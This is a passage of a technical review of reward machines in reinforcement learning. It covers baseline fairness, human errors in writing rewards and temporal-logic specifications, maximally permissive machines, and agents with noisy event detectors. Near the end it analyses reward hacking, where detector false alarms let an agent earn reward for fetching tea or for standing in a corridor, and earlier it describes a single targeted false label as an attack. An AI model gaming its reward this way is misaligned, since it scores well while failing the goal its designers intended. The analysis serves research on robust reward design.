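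| Network | Reward at the goal only | Plus 0.1 for progress along the path | Plus a small fee for stepping off the path | Plus a small reward for re-entering known cells | Goal only, with exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 31% | 0% | 3% | 18% |
| LSTM | 14% | 26% | 0% | 6% | 17% |
| RetNet | 16% | 75% | 0% | 7% | 56% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 67% | 0% | 2% | 63% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 44% | 0% | 2% | 34% |
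| no memory | 6% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

More frequent rewards helped only when they were given along the path, which the agent had to remember. Equally frequent rewards for re-entering known cells made performance worse. The penalty was the most damaging change, although it leaves the best policy unchanged, since an agent that knows the path never incurs it. Agents learned to avoid the penalty by staying on cells they knew were safe, and never reached the goal.

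A reward machine with a single state reproduces the original reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 before it. Showing the agent this machine wouldn't help, because it contains no information about the path, and with only one machine state CRM is identical to the baseline. For the agent to benefit from seeing the machine here, the designer has to write a different one that records progress along the path.

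### Were the baselines fair?

The baseline in the 2022 experiments had the advantage of receiving the machine state, which an agent with a black-box reward would not have. Comparing CRM with an agent that sees only the office cells would have produced a larger gap, but mostly because that agent lacks the memory the machine state provides.

In other respects the comparison favoured the new methods. In the water world, the baseline learned from 32 stored experiences at each step and kept the latest 50,000. CRM multiplied both numbers by the number of machine states, so with four states it learned from 128 experiences at a time. Some of its lead may come from this extra training, and a baseline with equally large batches would have shown how much. HRM's designers also helped it by leaving out subpolicies they knew to be useless. Neither advantage explains the robot's failure to run back and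 forth, because an agent that hardly ever finds a reward has almost nothing to learn from, however large its batches are.

The results also depend on the learning algorithm. All the robot experiments used DDPG, a method for continuous actions from the mid-2010s. *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains* (Sun and Lespérance, 2023) combined CRM with newer methods, including Soft Actor-Critic and TD3. CRM learned better policies faster with Soft Actor-Critic than with DDPG, though DDPG was more stable. Both CRM and HRM generally did worse with TD3 than with either of the others. The 9 laps and 6 laps are therefore results for particular combinations of methods, and a stronger baseline might have learned something in 30 million steps.

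We can be much more confident that exposing the machine speeds up learning than about how much it does. QR-Max and QR-MaxRM share a learning algorithm, and the one with the machine was several times faster in all three tasks. How much another task would gain from replay depends mainly on how often the agent, while working on one stage, does something that would count in another. This happens all the time in the office task and hardly ever in the race to F, where dividing the task into subtasks helps more. Exposing the machine helps little if a task has only one stage or if the agent can easily find the reward by itself.

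## Can people write and check a reward machine better than ordinary reward code?

An agent can only benefit from a reward machine if somebody has written a correct one. Researchers often say the format helps with this. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) calls reward machines and similar formal languages an "intuitive and expressive interface" for specifying tasks. Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, write that rewards based on temporal logic are easier to interpret and maintain, and cite two earlier papers for this. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) argues that rewards expressed as logic, automata or subgoals are easier to debug because people can read them. But Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, describe writing a machine for a non-trivial task as "challenging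 and prone to errors".

### What the format offers an author

For the coffee errand, a few lines of ordinary code would be enough, and a reward machine is hardly clearer. One line sets a flag when the robot picks up coffee, another ends the episode when it breaks a decoration, and a third gives a reward of 1 when it enters the office with the flag set.

The difference grows with the number of stages. In code, the current stage may be spread over several flags, and any line can change any of them, so a reader has to work out which combinations can occur. In a reward machine, each stage is a state, which the author can name, for example "has coffee". The transitions show the order of the stages, and a prohibition is a transition to a failing end state. The author also has to decide what every event does in every state, including combinations that are easy to overlook in code. Choosing the reward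 numbers is as hard as it is in code.

### What software can check

Suppose a designer makes some mistakes when writing the following machine for bringing both coffee and mail to the office. Each cell gives the next state, and the reward if it isn't 0. For simplicity, only one event can happen at a time, and steps without an event change nothing.

| Machine state | Coffee | Mail | Office | Drops coffee | Decoration |
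|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has nothing | has coffee, 0.1 | has mail | stay | stay | end |
| has coffee | stay | has mail | stay | has nothing | end |
| has mail | | stay | stay | stay | end |
| has both | stay | stay | end, 1 | has mail | end |

A search that follows every transition from "has nothing" shows that "has both" is unreachable, so no agent can earn the reward of 1. The error is in the "has coffee" row, where the mail entry should lead to "has both".

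The "has mail" row has no entry for coffee. A reward machine needs a next state for every set of events, so software can report the gap. It could instead keep the machine in its current state by default, as Varricchione and colleagues do for events that fit none of their plans. Defaults save writing but also hide omissions. If the designer had forgotten the whole decoration column, the default would let the agent break decorations freely. When several events can be true at once, the software should also check for conditions that can hold together but lead to different states.

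Searching backwards from the transitions that give a reward finds all the states from which the agent can still earn something. Any other state is a dead end. "Has mail" is a dead end, so an agent that fetches the mail first can't succeed. The end state after a broken decoration is also a dead end, but the designer intended it, so a person has to check the list and decide which ones are mistakes.

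**Cycles that give repeated rewards.** The designer added a reward of 0.1 for picking up coffee to encourage the robot, and sensibly sent the machine back to "has nothing" if the robot drops it, but together these transitions let the robot collect 0.1 repeatedly. Suppose one round takes four steps, and that in a corrected machine the robot could finish the errand 12 steps after first picking up coffee. With $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing the errand is worth more than repeating the loop forever (0.38 versus 0.29), but with $\gamma = 0.99$, the loop is worth more (2.54 versus 0.99). The graph contains neither distances nor the discount factor, so the check can list the loop but can't determine whether it is worth more than the errand. A listed cycle may also be intentional, as in a machine that rewards a robot for patrolling.

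To check whether two machines are equivalent, software can run them side by side on all possible events and keep track of the pair of states they are in. Machines with $m$ and $n$ states have at most $mn$ such pairs. For the two coffee machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues published, the search finds a difference in two steps, in the case of the vase on the office threshold. If the designer tells the software that no cell is both an office and a decoration, it finds no difference.

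Ordinary code can contain all of these mistakes, and tests may find some of them. But no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always return the same reward. The checks are less useful for the more general kind of reward machine, which attaches a reward function to each state, because those functions are ordinary code. Checking a machine's graph also won't reveal that it rewards tea when the designer wanted coffee.

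### How well do experts write ordinary rewards?

There appears to be no published study in which people write or check reward machines, so the evidence comes from studies of other formats, starting with ordinary reward functions.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight driving publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards. Of the ten papers it focused on, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. A published reward machine would supply the rewards and the events that end the task, but not the discount factor or the time step.

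Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, more than half of them PhD students, as they spent an hour on a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random, can only eat when it isn't thirsty, and should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty.

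Even so, 53% of the submitted rewards failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy for the reward was not the best policy for the game. 83% of the rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that most participants (83%) chose numbers according to how good each situation seemed. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

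Someone writing a reward machine also has to choose the reward numbers, and could make the same mistake. If the machine had a separate state for each of the four situations, the cycle check would list the loop that gives a reward of 0.3 per step for staying hungry. But the simplest machine for this game has only one state, because the environment already records hunger and thirst. Every positive reward is then part of a cycle, including the ones the designer wants, so the list would help little.

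### How well do people read and write formal specifications?

Temporal logic is closer to reward machines, since software can translate many of its formulas into them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist gave a talk on linear temporal logic containing a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They collected revealing questions in a round with 90 students, then tested three more groups. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

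| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

All the researchers had seen the logic before, and most worked in formal methods. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) later extended the studies to LTL$_f$, the version of LTL for finite sequences.

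The most common writing mistake was to leave out "always". In the coffee formula, $\Box \neg d$ means "never step on a decoration". Without the box, $\neg d$ forbids decorations at the first step only, and software would turn this into a machine that lets the agent step on them from then on. In a diagram of that machine, the only transition to the failing state would come from the start state, which a reader might spot more easily than a missing symbol. Someone who writes the machine directly can't leave out "always", but has to repeat the prohibition in every state and may forget one.

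Checking somebody else's specification seems to be even harder. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of rules guaranteed that a team would win a game of capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which can refer to measurements and time intervals. A set of rules counted as valid only if every plan that obeyed it won. Each participant judged 30 cases, choosing "valid", "invalid because no plan can obey the rules" or "invalid because the team can lose".

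Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between a formula, a version in indented English and a decision tree, although they tended to prefer the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were just as confident when wrong as when right.

Participants tended to err towards approval. They did better on valid rules, and when the rules allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or something similar, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

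In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), some participants drew example routes before they answered. Some of this group also got automatic feedback on whether their routes obeyed the rules. The 55 participants were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. Neither the drawing nor the feedback made a significant difference.

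### Recognising one behaviour, or ruling out all the bad ones

People did much better in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025). Fifteen participants read a goal or a reward function and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right for 93% of the goals and 91% of the rewards, though most participants in the study had never taken a course in AI. They only had to recognise one behaviour, while Siu and colleagues' participants had to rule out every losing plan. That difference is a likelier explanation for the gap than the simplicity of the tasks, because the capture-the-flag games were simple too.

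Reading a reward machine probably involves the same two kinds of work. Anyone can follow a single trip through the coffee task's reward machine, but few people would think to try an office with a vase on the threshold. Software can search for such cases, for example by looking for any sequence of events that gives a reward after a decoration has broken, and a person could judge whether the result matters. Siu and colleagues similarly propose showing example runs next to a specification. Hurley and colleagues' results suggest that making people come up with the examples themselves isn't enough.

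Rani and colleagues also tested writing by asking another 15 people to watch videos of tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and specify the behaviour they saw. For a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they gave scores to combinations of facts and actions. Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that was true only during the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot puts the suitcase down at the end.

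A follow-up with five people used videos that showed which facts became false, and 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. But in the main study, people took 81% longer to write a reward than a goal, and 87% found goals easier.

The suitcase mistake is the best hint in these studies that reward machines might suit people. Participants described a procedure when the format required an end state, and a reward machine would have let them write the procedure down. Rani and colleagues call reward machines a promising format and suggest including them in a future comparison.

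### Machines that forbid good solutions

A procedure can also be too detailed. In Rani and colleagues' main study, 36% of the rewards were correct but had more non-zero scores than necessary, and 9% were correct but left several behaviours equally good. Unnecessary detail in a reward machine can make the agent's best policy worse, because the machine may not reward ways of doing the task that its author didn't think of.

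Varricchione and colleagues give the example of building a bridge in a world like Minecraft. The agent can make a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed, or an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory. Given these recipes, a planning program might return the plan "get wood, get grass, use the toolshed". Software can turn the plan into a reward machine, but the machine will require that order even if the grass is closer. A partial-order plan lets the agent collect the wood and grass in either order before it uses the toolshed. But it still rules out the iron bridge, which may be quicker to build from where the agent starts.

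Their solution is to compute all the partial-order plans for a goal and combine them into one "maximally permissive" reward machine. Its states record the progress the agent has made along any of the plans. The agent receives $-1$ for each step until it reaches the goal, so faster is better. They prove that, from every starting state $s$, the best policies under the three kinds of machine satisfy

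$$v_{\text{all plans}}(s) \;\ge\; v_{\text{one partial-order plan}}(s) \;\ge\; v_{\text{one sequence}}(s)$$

where $v$ is the expected return and the sequence is one of the orders that the partial-order plan allows. The reason is simple: any behaviour that succeeds under the stricter machine also succeeds under the more permissive one.

This compares the machines only with one another, so the best policy under the most permissive one could still be slower than necessary. A further theorem shows that it is as fast as possible if the planner's description of the world can express the goal and some fastest way of reaching the goal passes through all the steps of one of the plans in an allowed order. If the description leaves out grass, no plan will include the rope bridge. The author therefore no longer has to think of every order, but still has to think of every relevant material and tool.

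In experiments on grids of 41 by 41 cells, agents trained for 10 million steps on each of ten maps. They had to build a bridge, collect gold (which requires a bridge), or collect either gold or a gem. In all three tasks, the permissive machine led to higher rewards than machines built from single plans. On one map for the last task, these were the results from the same starting point:

| Machine built from | Steps to finish |
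|---|---|
| all plans | 60 |
| the plan for the gem | 60 |
| the plan for gold by rope bridge | 63 |
| the plan for gold by iron bridge | never finished |

A designer who happened to pick the gem plan would have lost nothing here, but the best plan depends on where the agent starts. Agents learned more slowly with the permissive machine in every task, most noticeably when they could choose between gold and a gem. The machine permits more routes, so agents have more to explore. Varricchione and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly when the quality of the final policy matters most.

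### Does it stay readable?

Permissive machines are also larger, and in the worst case the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions available to the planner. For example, a machine for ten errands in a fixed order needs only ten transitions, but the 1,024-state machine for doing them in any order needs 5,120. Forbidding decorations adds about a thousand more.

Varricchione and colleagues' construction can make this worse, because its states also record the order in which the agent did things. For ten independent errands, it would produce more than six million states. Most are redundant, since an agent that has done errands A and B has the same errands left whichever it did first. Software can merge states that lead to the same rewards from then on, which brings the total back to 1,024. Merging helps the learning program a good deal, but it doesn't make the machine easy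 for a person to read.

A designer can keep the parts readable by writing ten small machines, one per errand, and having software run them in parallel. But if the machines' rewards are added together, an agent that does nine of the ten errands still gets most of the reward. To reward only the full set, the designer needs a rule that connects the machines, and a reader has to understand that rule too.

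Adalat and Belardinelli instead use monitors that keep numbers in registers, such as the highest value a condition has reached so far, and can reward partial progress. When a formula joins two conditions with "and", the construction pairs every state of one monitor with every state of the other. They prove that the overhead still grows only linearly with the formula's length, because the states only count the first few steps and the registers store what the monitor needs to remember. This keeps the graph small, but a reader can no longer tell from it what the agent has achieved.

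For large tasks, people will probably read a shorter source, such as a formula or a list of recipes, and leave the full machine to software. It is uncertain how much this helps. Siu and colleagues found that a specification's length had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly, but their specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols.

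## What happens when the agent misdetects events?

A reward machine follows its rules exactly, but its input comes from the labelling function. On a robot, that function is likely to be a classifier that works from camera images, and it can make mistakes, such as failing to recognise coffee. A designer can't find these mistakes by checking the machine's transitions.

Even an accurate detector can be unreliable about rare events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives an example from the office grid, where two of the 108 cells have coffee. The coffee sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it fires, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent has really reached coffee:

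$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

About a third of all alarms are false because the sensor can misfire in any of the other 106 cells. An office sensor of the same quality would be wrong slightly more than half the time it fires, because there is only one office cell. Both figures assume that the agent is equally likely to be in any cell.

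### How much damage does a false label do?

A reward machine makes detection errors persist. If the sensor wrongly reports coffee, the machine moves to $u_1$ and stays there, so the agent walks to the office without coffee even if the sensor makes no further errors.

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti measured the effect of misdetected events in two small worlds where the agent sees only the room it is in. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, then must find it. In SymbolWorld, a symbol in the first room, sometimes with an arrow, tells the agent what to fetch and from which room. Ten agents per world trained with correct machines and labels until they always succeeded. The researchers then tampered with a share of the labels, each time deleting one event or replacing it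 with a random one.

| Labels tampered with | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |

Failures in SymbolWorld were worse than those in CookieWorld, although SymbolWorld looks much safer. Agents that failed in SymbolWorld always fetched the wrong symbol, whereas those that failed in CookieWorld ran out of time. A SymbolWorld episode takes about 20 steps, so at 30% noise nearly every episode contains a false label. Most of these labels are harmless, but a false label can cause a failure when the agent first sees its instruction. If noise turns that instruction into another valid one, the machine moves to the state for the wrong errand, and the agent competently carries out that errand.

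Random noise rarely falls at that moment, but an attacker could target it and would need only one false label. An agent's success rate under random noise is therefore a poor guide to how well it would withstand a deliberate attack.

Hiding events seems to do less damage than inventing them. Nodari's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls hiding events a "blinding" attack. With half the labels affected at random, CookieWorld agents failed about 12% of the time, compared with 55% in the tampering experiment. SymbolWorld agents were unaffected, and agents in a third environment, Keys World, did moderately worse. Hiding events is probably less harmful because an agent can often detect a missed event later, for example by staying in the same room, whereas a false event can move the machine to a state it can't leave.

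### The machine state becomes a hidden variable

Nodari and Cerutti's agents encountered the noise only after training. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked how an agent should learn if its detector is unreliable from the start.

In this set-up, a true labelling function determines the rewards, but the agent cannot access it. Instead, the agent has a detector that uses the history of observations and actions to estimate something useful, such as the current events. During training, the agent also receives the true rewards. After training, it acts using only its observations and the detector.

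Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. The hidden state is the product state $\langle s,u \rangle$. The agent can always work out $u$ by running the machine if the labels are reliable, but otherwise it can at best work out the probability of each machine state given its history, $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$.

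The choice of detector provably has no effect on which behaviour is optimal. A detector computes its output from the agent's history, so an agent with enough memory and training could do without it. If the agent observes the full environment state, access to the true labels doesn't change the optimal behaviour either, because the states and actions determine the labels.

That changes when part of the environment is hidden. In Li and colleagues' example, the environment is in one of two states for the whole episode, and the agent earns 1 on every step where its action matches the state. The agent's observations are the same in both states, so without labels it can only guess, and it earns half the possible reward on average. If a true label reveals the state after the first step, the agent can match it on every later step.

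### Three ways to track the machine state

In theory, a bad detector only makes learning harder, but a learner with limited time needs a good estimate of the machine state. Li and colleagues compare three ways of getting one.

The simplest approach is to trust each label. The detector outputs the events it rates most likely, and the program updates the reward machine's state to match. An error carries over to every later step, and the agent has no way to represent uncertainty.

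Independent belief updating keeps a probability $\tilde u_t(u)$ for every machine state. After each step, the detector gives a probability $M(h_t)[\sigma]$ for each possible set of events $\sigma$, and the program passes the old probabilities along the machine's transitions:

$$\tilde u_t(u) = \sum_{\substack{u',\,\sigma \\ \delta_u(u',\sigma) = u}} \tilde u_{t-1}(u')\; M(h_t)[\sigma]$$

This looks careful, but it treats the uncertainty at each step as unrelated to the uncertainty at every other step.

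Temporal dependency modelling predicts the probability of each machine state directly from the whole history. In most of Li and colleagues' experiments, a recurrent neural network trained on episodes with known machine states makes this prediction.

#### Digging for gold

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot knows its position but can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. It assigns each cell a fixed probability of containing gold.

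Suppose a robot digs in a cell that it believes has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Independent updating correctly gives a 0.3 probability that the robot has gold after the first dig. If the robot digs there again, the update wrongly treats the second dig as a new draw with a 0.3 chance of success. After $k$ digs, it puts the probability of having gold at $1 - 0.7^k$.

| Digs in the same cell | Probability by independent updating | Correct probability |
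|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Either every dig in the cell yields gold or none does. This cell contains pyrite, and the robot has become almost certain of something false without learning anything. In this small grid, the robot can avoid this by updating its belief only on the first dig in each cell. That doesn't work for camera images, because the agent never sees exactly the same image twice, but the detector may make the same mistake on all similar images.

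How much a repeated reading should change the agent's belief depends on why the detector errs. Suppose the 99% coffee sensor fires twice while the agent stands still. If its errors are independent from step to step, the second alarm raises the probability of coffee from 65% to 99.5%. If the sensor mistakes the same brown stain for coffee every time, the probability stays at 65%. Independent updating gives 88% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

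Independent updating also can't correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.5 that it is carrying coffee, then looks into its cup and finds it empty. The reward machine for the coffee task has no transition from $u_1$ back to $u_0$, so none of that 0.5 can return to $u_0$, whatever event probabilities the detector now outputs. Li and colleagues prove that, with an ideal detector in a partly hidden environment, only the prediction from the whole history can always represent the correct probabilities.

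### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues trained agents on the gold task and three harder ones. In Traffic Light, the agent drives to a package and back through an intersection. It has only a forward-facing camera, and if it runs a red light, it receives the penalty when it gets home. In Kitchen, the agent must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house, but it can't see the kitchen from the foyer where it starts. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car reads the name of a colour and must touch only the pillar of that colour, then enter a portal.

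| Task | Trusting each label | Independent updating | Predicting from the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | digs up pyrite nearby, goes straight to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
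| Colour Matching | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy |

The robot that trusts its labels makes its mistake when it digs at a pyrite cell that it believes is 60% likely to contain gold. The detector rounds this up to "gold", so after one dig the robot is certain that it has succeeded.

Rounding also explains why the car reverses into the intersection. When it enters backwards, its camera can't see the light. The chance of red is usually below 50%, so the detector rounds this down and reports no violation, and the estimated machine state never includes the possibility of a penalty. Independent updating keeps track of that possibility, and the agent using it learned to face the light and wait.

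The ranking of the two methods reverses in the kitchen task. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, so the chance that all three are done is 1 in 27, or about 4%. Independent updating treats every step in the foyer as a new chance for each chore to be done. After ten steps, it gives each chore a 98% probability of being done, and all three together about 95%. Entering the kitchen and doing chores carry small penalties, so the agent has no apparent reason to go in. The label-trusting agent rounds 1/3 down to "not done" for every chore. Its estimate is often wrong too, but it leads the agent to enter the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing.

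All these agents received true rewards during training. The agent in the foyer, for example, earned nothing for an uncleaned kitchen. One likely reason it didn't learn better is that its estimate of the machine state was much the same before it entered the kitchen as after it cleaned it. The agent then had to give similar values to two very different situations, unless it learned to ignore the estimate and rely on its own memory.

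#### Against an oracle and a plain memory

Li and colleagues compared these agents with an "oracle" that had the true labels, and with an agent that had memory but didn't use the reward machine. In the three harder tasks, the memory-only agent was a recurrent network trained with PPO. Over eight runs per task, the agent that predicted the machine state from the whole history learned about as fast as the oracle and ended with similar rewards. The memory-only agent made little progress on any task.

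The comparison is uneven because the detectors in the three harder tasks had trained on 2,000 episodes with true labels and machine states, amounting to 3.7 million steps in Colour Matching, while the memory-only agent had no such data. Some of its deficit may therefore come from the missing labels rather than from ignoring the machine's structure, especially as Allchin found that training a network to predict the true state helped a great deal with hard automata. The need for true machine states is also the method's main practical weakness. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare for a network to learn, and the network must be retrained for every new machine.

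An agent can sometimes work around a poor estimate of the machine state. In Colour Matching, all three agents learned the task, even though only the prediction from the whole history tracked the state accurately on recorded random drives. The detectors were least certain when the car was near the distance at which it counts as touching a pillar, and a trained agent could avoid that uncertainty by driving closer.

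A general-purpose model can also serve as the detector. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, pictures of the Traffic Light grid and asked for the colour of the cell the agent was in. Although GPT-4o wasn't trained on the task, its answers let the two simpler methods estimate the machine state almost as accurately as a specially trained network did. The test used recorded random drives, so no agent learned to drive with GPT-4o's labels. A better vision model wouldn't stop the car from reversing through the intersection, because the image doesn't show the light's colour when the car enters backwards, so the method of tracking the machine state has to deal with that uncertainty.

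### Learning the machine from noisy labels

All these agents had a correct machine. If the agent must infer the machine from experience, false labels can corrupt both the machine it learns and its estimate of the machine's current state. Earlier methods looked for a machine that explained every recorded episode, so a single sensor error could force them to learn a wrong one.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prob-IRM, a method that can disregard some of its evidence. Prob-IRM samples sequences of events from each episode's record of event probabilities, so an event with a probability of 0.9 appears in about nine out of ten sequences. A logic-learning program then looks for the machine with the lowest total penalty. Longer machines get a larger penalty, and each sequence the machine fails to explain adds to it in proportion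 to how often that sequence came up. The program can therefore leave an odd sequence unexplained if explaining it would make the machine too complicated.

The agent starts learning its task with the first machine it infers, and infers a new one when the machine's predictions differ too much from the real outcomes. The method therefore assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode succeeded, for example because a person checks.

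In their 2024 experiments, Parać and colleagues set the probability that a detected event was real to 90%, 80% or 50%. When only the events needed first were noisy, agents that inferred their reward machines mostly did as well as agents with handcrafted ones. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee and mail task and the two noisiest versions of the patrol task. When all three sensors for the coffee task were noisy, training at 50% didn't finish within 24 hours, and the method was reliable only down to about 75%.

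Parać and colleagues also tested the simpler option of treating an event as true whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. When detections were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent learned nothing.

The follow-up, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, replaced the tables with neural networks and added the water world of moving balls. It compared Prob-IRM with ISA, the method it builds on, which assumes every label is correct. ISA did well in the office with perfect sensors but did worse with noise, most of all on the patrol task. A recurrent network without a reward machine failed all three office tasks even with perfect sensors. Prob-IRM solved the coffee task and the coffee and mail task at every noise level tested, down to 80%. On the patrol task, it was reliable at 90% but did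 worse at 80% because of one difficult set of maps.

Longer tasks are the main difficulty. At 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. As a rough guide, if each detection is right with probability 0.8, all of them are right 51% of the time for three places but only 33% for five, so the program has fewer clean examples of longer tasks to learn from. Inferring machines also takes up more of the running time. On the patrol, it took about 0.2% with perfect sensors, but 27% on average at 80%, and 75% in the worst run.

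In most of these tests, the agent was given the exact reliability of its sensors. A harder test on the coffee task used trained classifiers, which made different kinds of errors for different events and were especially poor at recognising decorations. Agents with a handcrafted machine fell short of the optimum, and agents that inferred one did only slightly worse. On this task, the poor classifiers hurt performance more than having to infer the machine did.

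Prob-IRM uses the independent update, so its probabilities also rise when the agent stands still. The researchers acknowledge this but saw little practical effect in their experiments. That fits Li and colleagues' results, in which the same update did no harm in some tasks but ruined performance in others.

### Machines without a labelling function

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labelling function. Each transition in a symbolic reward machine has a condition on the environment state, such as "$x$ is at least 2 and less than 3", instead of an event such as "coffee". They do this mainly for convenience, since standard simulators don't output events and somebody has to write a labelling function for each environment and extend it for new tasks.

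An agent can use such a machine just as it uses an ordinary one. Krug and Neider's version of QRM evaluates the conditions for every machine state after each step. With the same random seeds, it performed identically to QRM. A second algorithm infers the machine, including the numbers in its conditions, from states and rewards alone. It performed optimally on two office tasks in a discrete grid, and well but not optimally in a continuous office and on a hilly track where the agent drives a car.

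A condition on coordinates is still a detector. It is exact here because the simulator provides exact values and two numbers describe the whole state (two coordinates in the office, or the car's position and velocity). Writing a condition on camera pixels that is true exactly when the image shows coffee would be as hard as building a coffee classifier. A robot with an imprecise estimate of its position would also misjudge the edges of a cell. Such errors could most affect the algorithm that infers the machine, because it requires a machine that reproduces every reward in its stored examples exactly and, like ISA, it cannot discard a false reading.

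### When the detector's mistakes pay

In Li and colleagues' experiments, misdetection only reduced the agent's reward. The robot that delivered pyrite earned nothing for it, and the car that reversed through a red light was penalized when it got home. In both cases the agent misjudged its progress through the task, and it would earn more with a better detector.

On a real robot, there may be no true labelling function to compute the rewards, so the reward machine has to run on the detector's labels. Suppose the coffee detector also fires at the tea machine, which is closer to the office. With true rewards, bringing tea earns 0, and an agent that knows its position can learn to walk past the tea machine. If the detector's labels determine the reward, bringing tea earns 1 and takes less time than bringing coffee, so it is the optimal policy, and more training makes the agent better at it. This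 is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the specified reward but fails the intended goal.

The design of Prob-IRM leaves room for this. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the agent's reward at each step, apart from shaping, is the change in its estimated probability of success minus the change in its estimated probability of failure:

$$r_t = \big[\tilde u_{t+1}(\text{success}) - \tilde u_t(\text{success})\big] - \big[\tilde u_{t+1}(\text{failure}) - \tilde u_t(\text{failure})\big]$$

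The probability of success minus the probability of failure starts at zero, so these changes add up to its final value over an episode. The agent is therefore rewarded for evidence of a delivery, whether or not it has made one.

Suppose an agent with the 99% coffee and office sensors and a perfect decoration sensor stands in an empty corridor for a whole episode of 500 steps. Each noisy sensor gives about five false alarms. Every coffee alarm moves 65% of the probability in $u_0$ to $u_1$, and every office alarm moves 48% of the probability in $u_1$ to success. If nothing ends the episode early, the agent collects on average more than three quarters of the full reward. The sensor probabilities assumed that the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, which is false when the agent chooses where to stand.

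The sensors in the paper's experiments were more accurate than this, but a related effect appeared. When all three sensors were noisy, agents with the handcrafted reward machine for the coffee task did worse than agents that had inferred one. False alarms kept raising the handcrafted machine's estimated probability of success, and the program stops an episode once the task is probably over by that estimate. The probability happened to rise more slowly in the inferred machine.

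A designer could close this loophole without adding any assumptions to the method. Prob-IRM already requires someone to know the true outcome of every episode, so the designer could base the agent's reward on that outcome and use the estimated probabilities only to track progress.

Without such a check, an error that raises the agent's reward is much harder to notice than one that lowers it. An agent that misjudges its progress earns little reward, so its designer can see that something is wrong. An agent that is mistakenly rewarded for fetching tea has a perfect record, and its designer will discover the mistake only by checking some deliveries independently of the detector that determines the reward.

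## Can a language model write the machine, or can it be learned from data?

A new task needs its own reward machine and often new detectors. Both take expert work to build. To avoid this work, researchers have used language models to write the machine from a description of the task, and programs to infer it from recorded episodes.

### Writing the machine from a description

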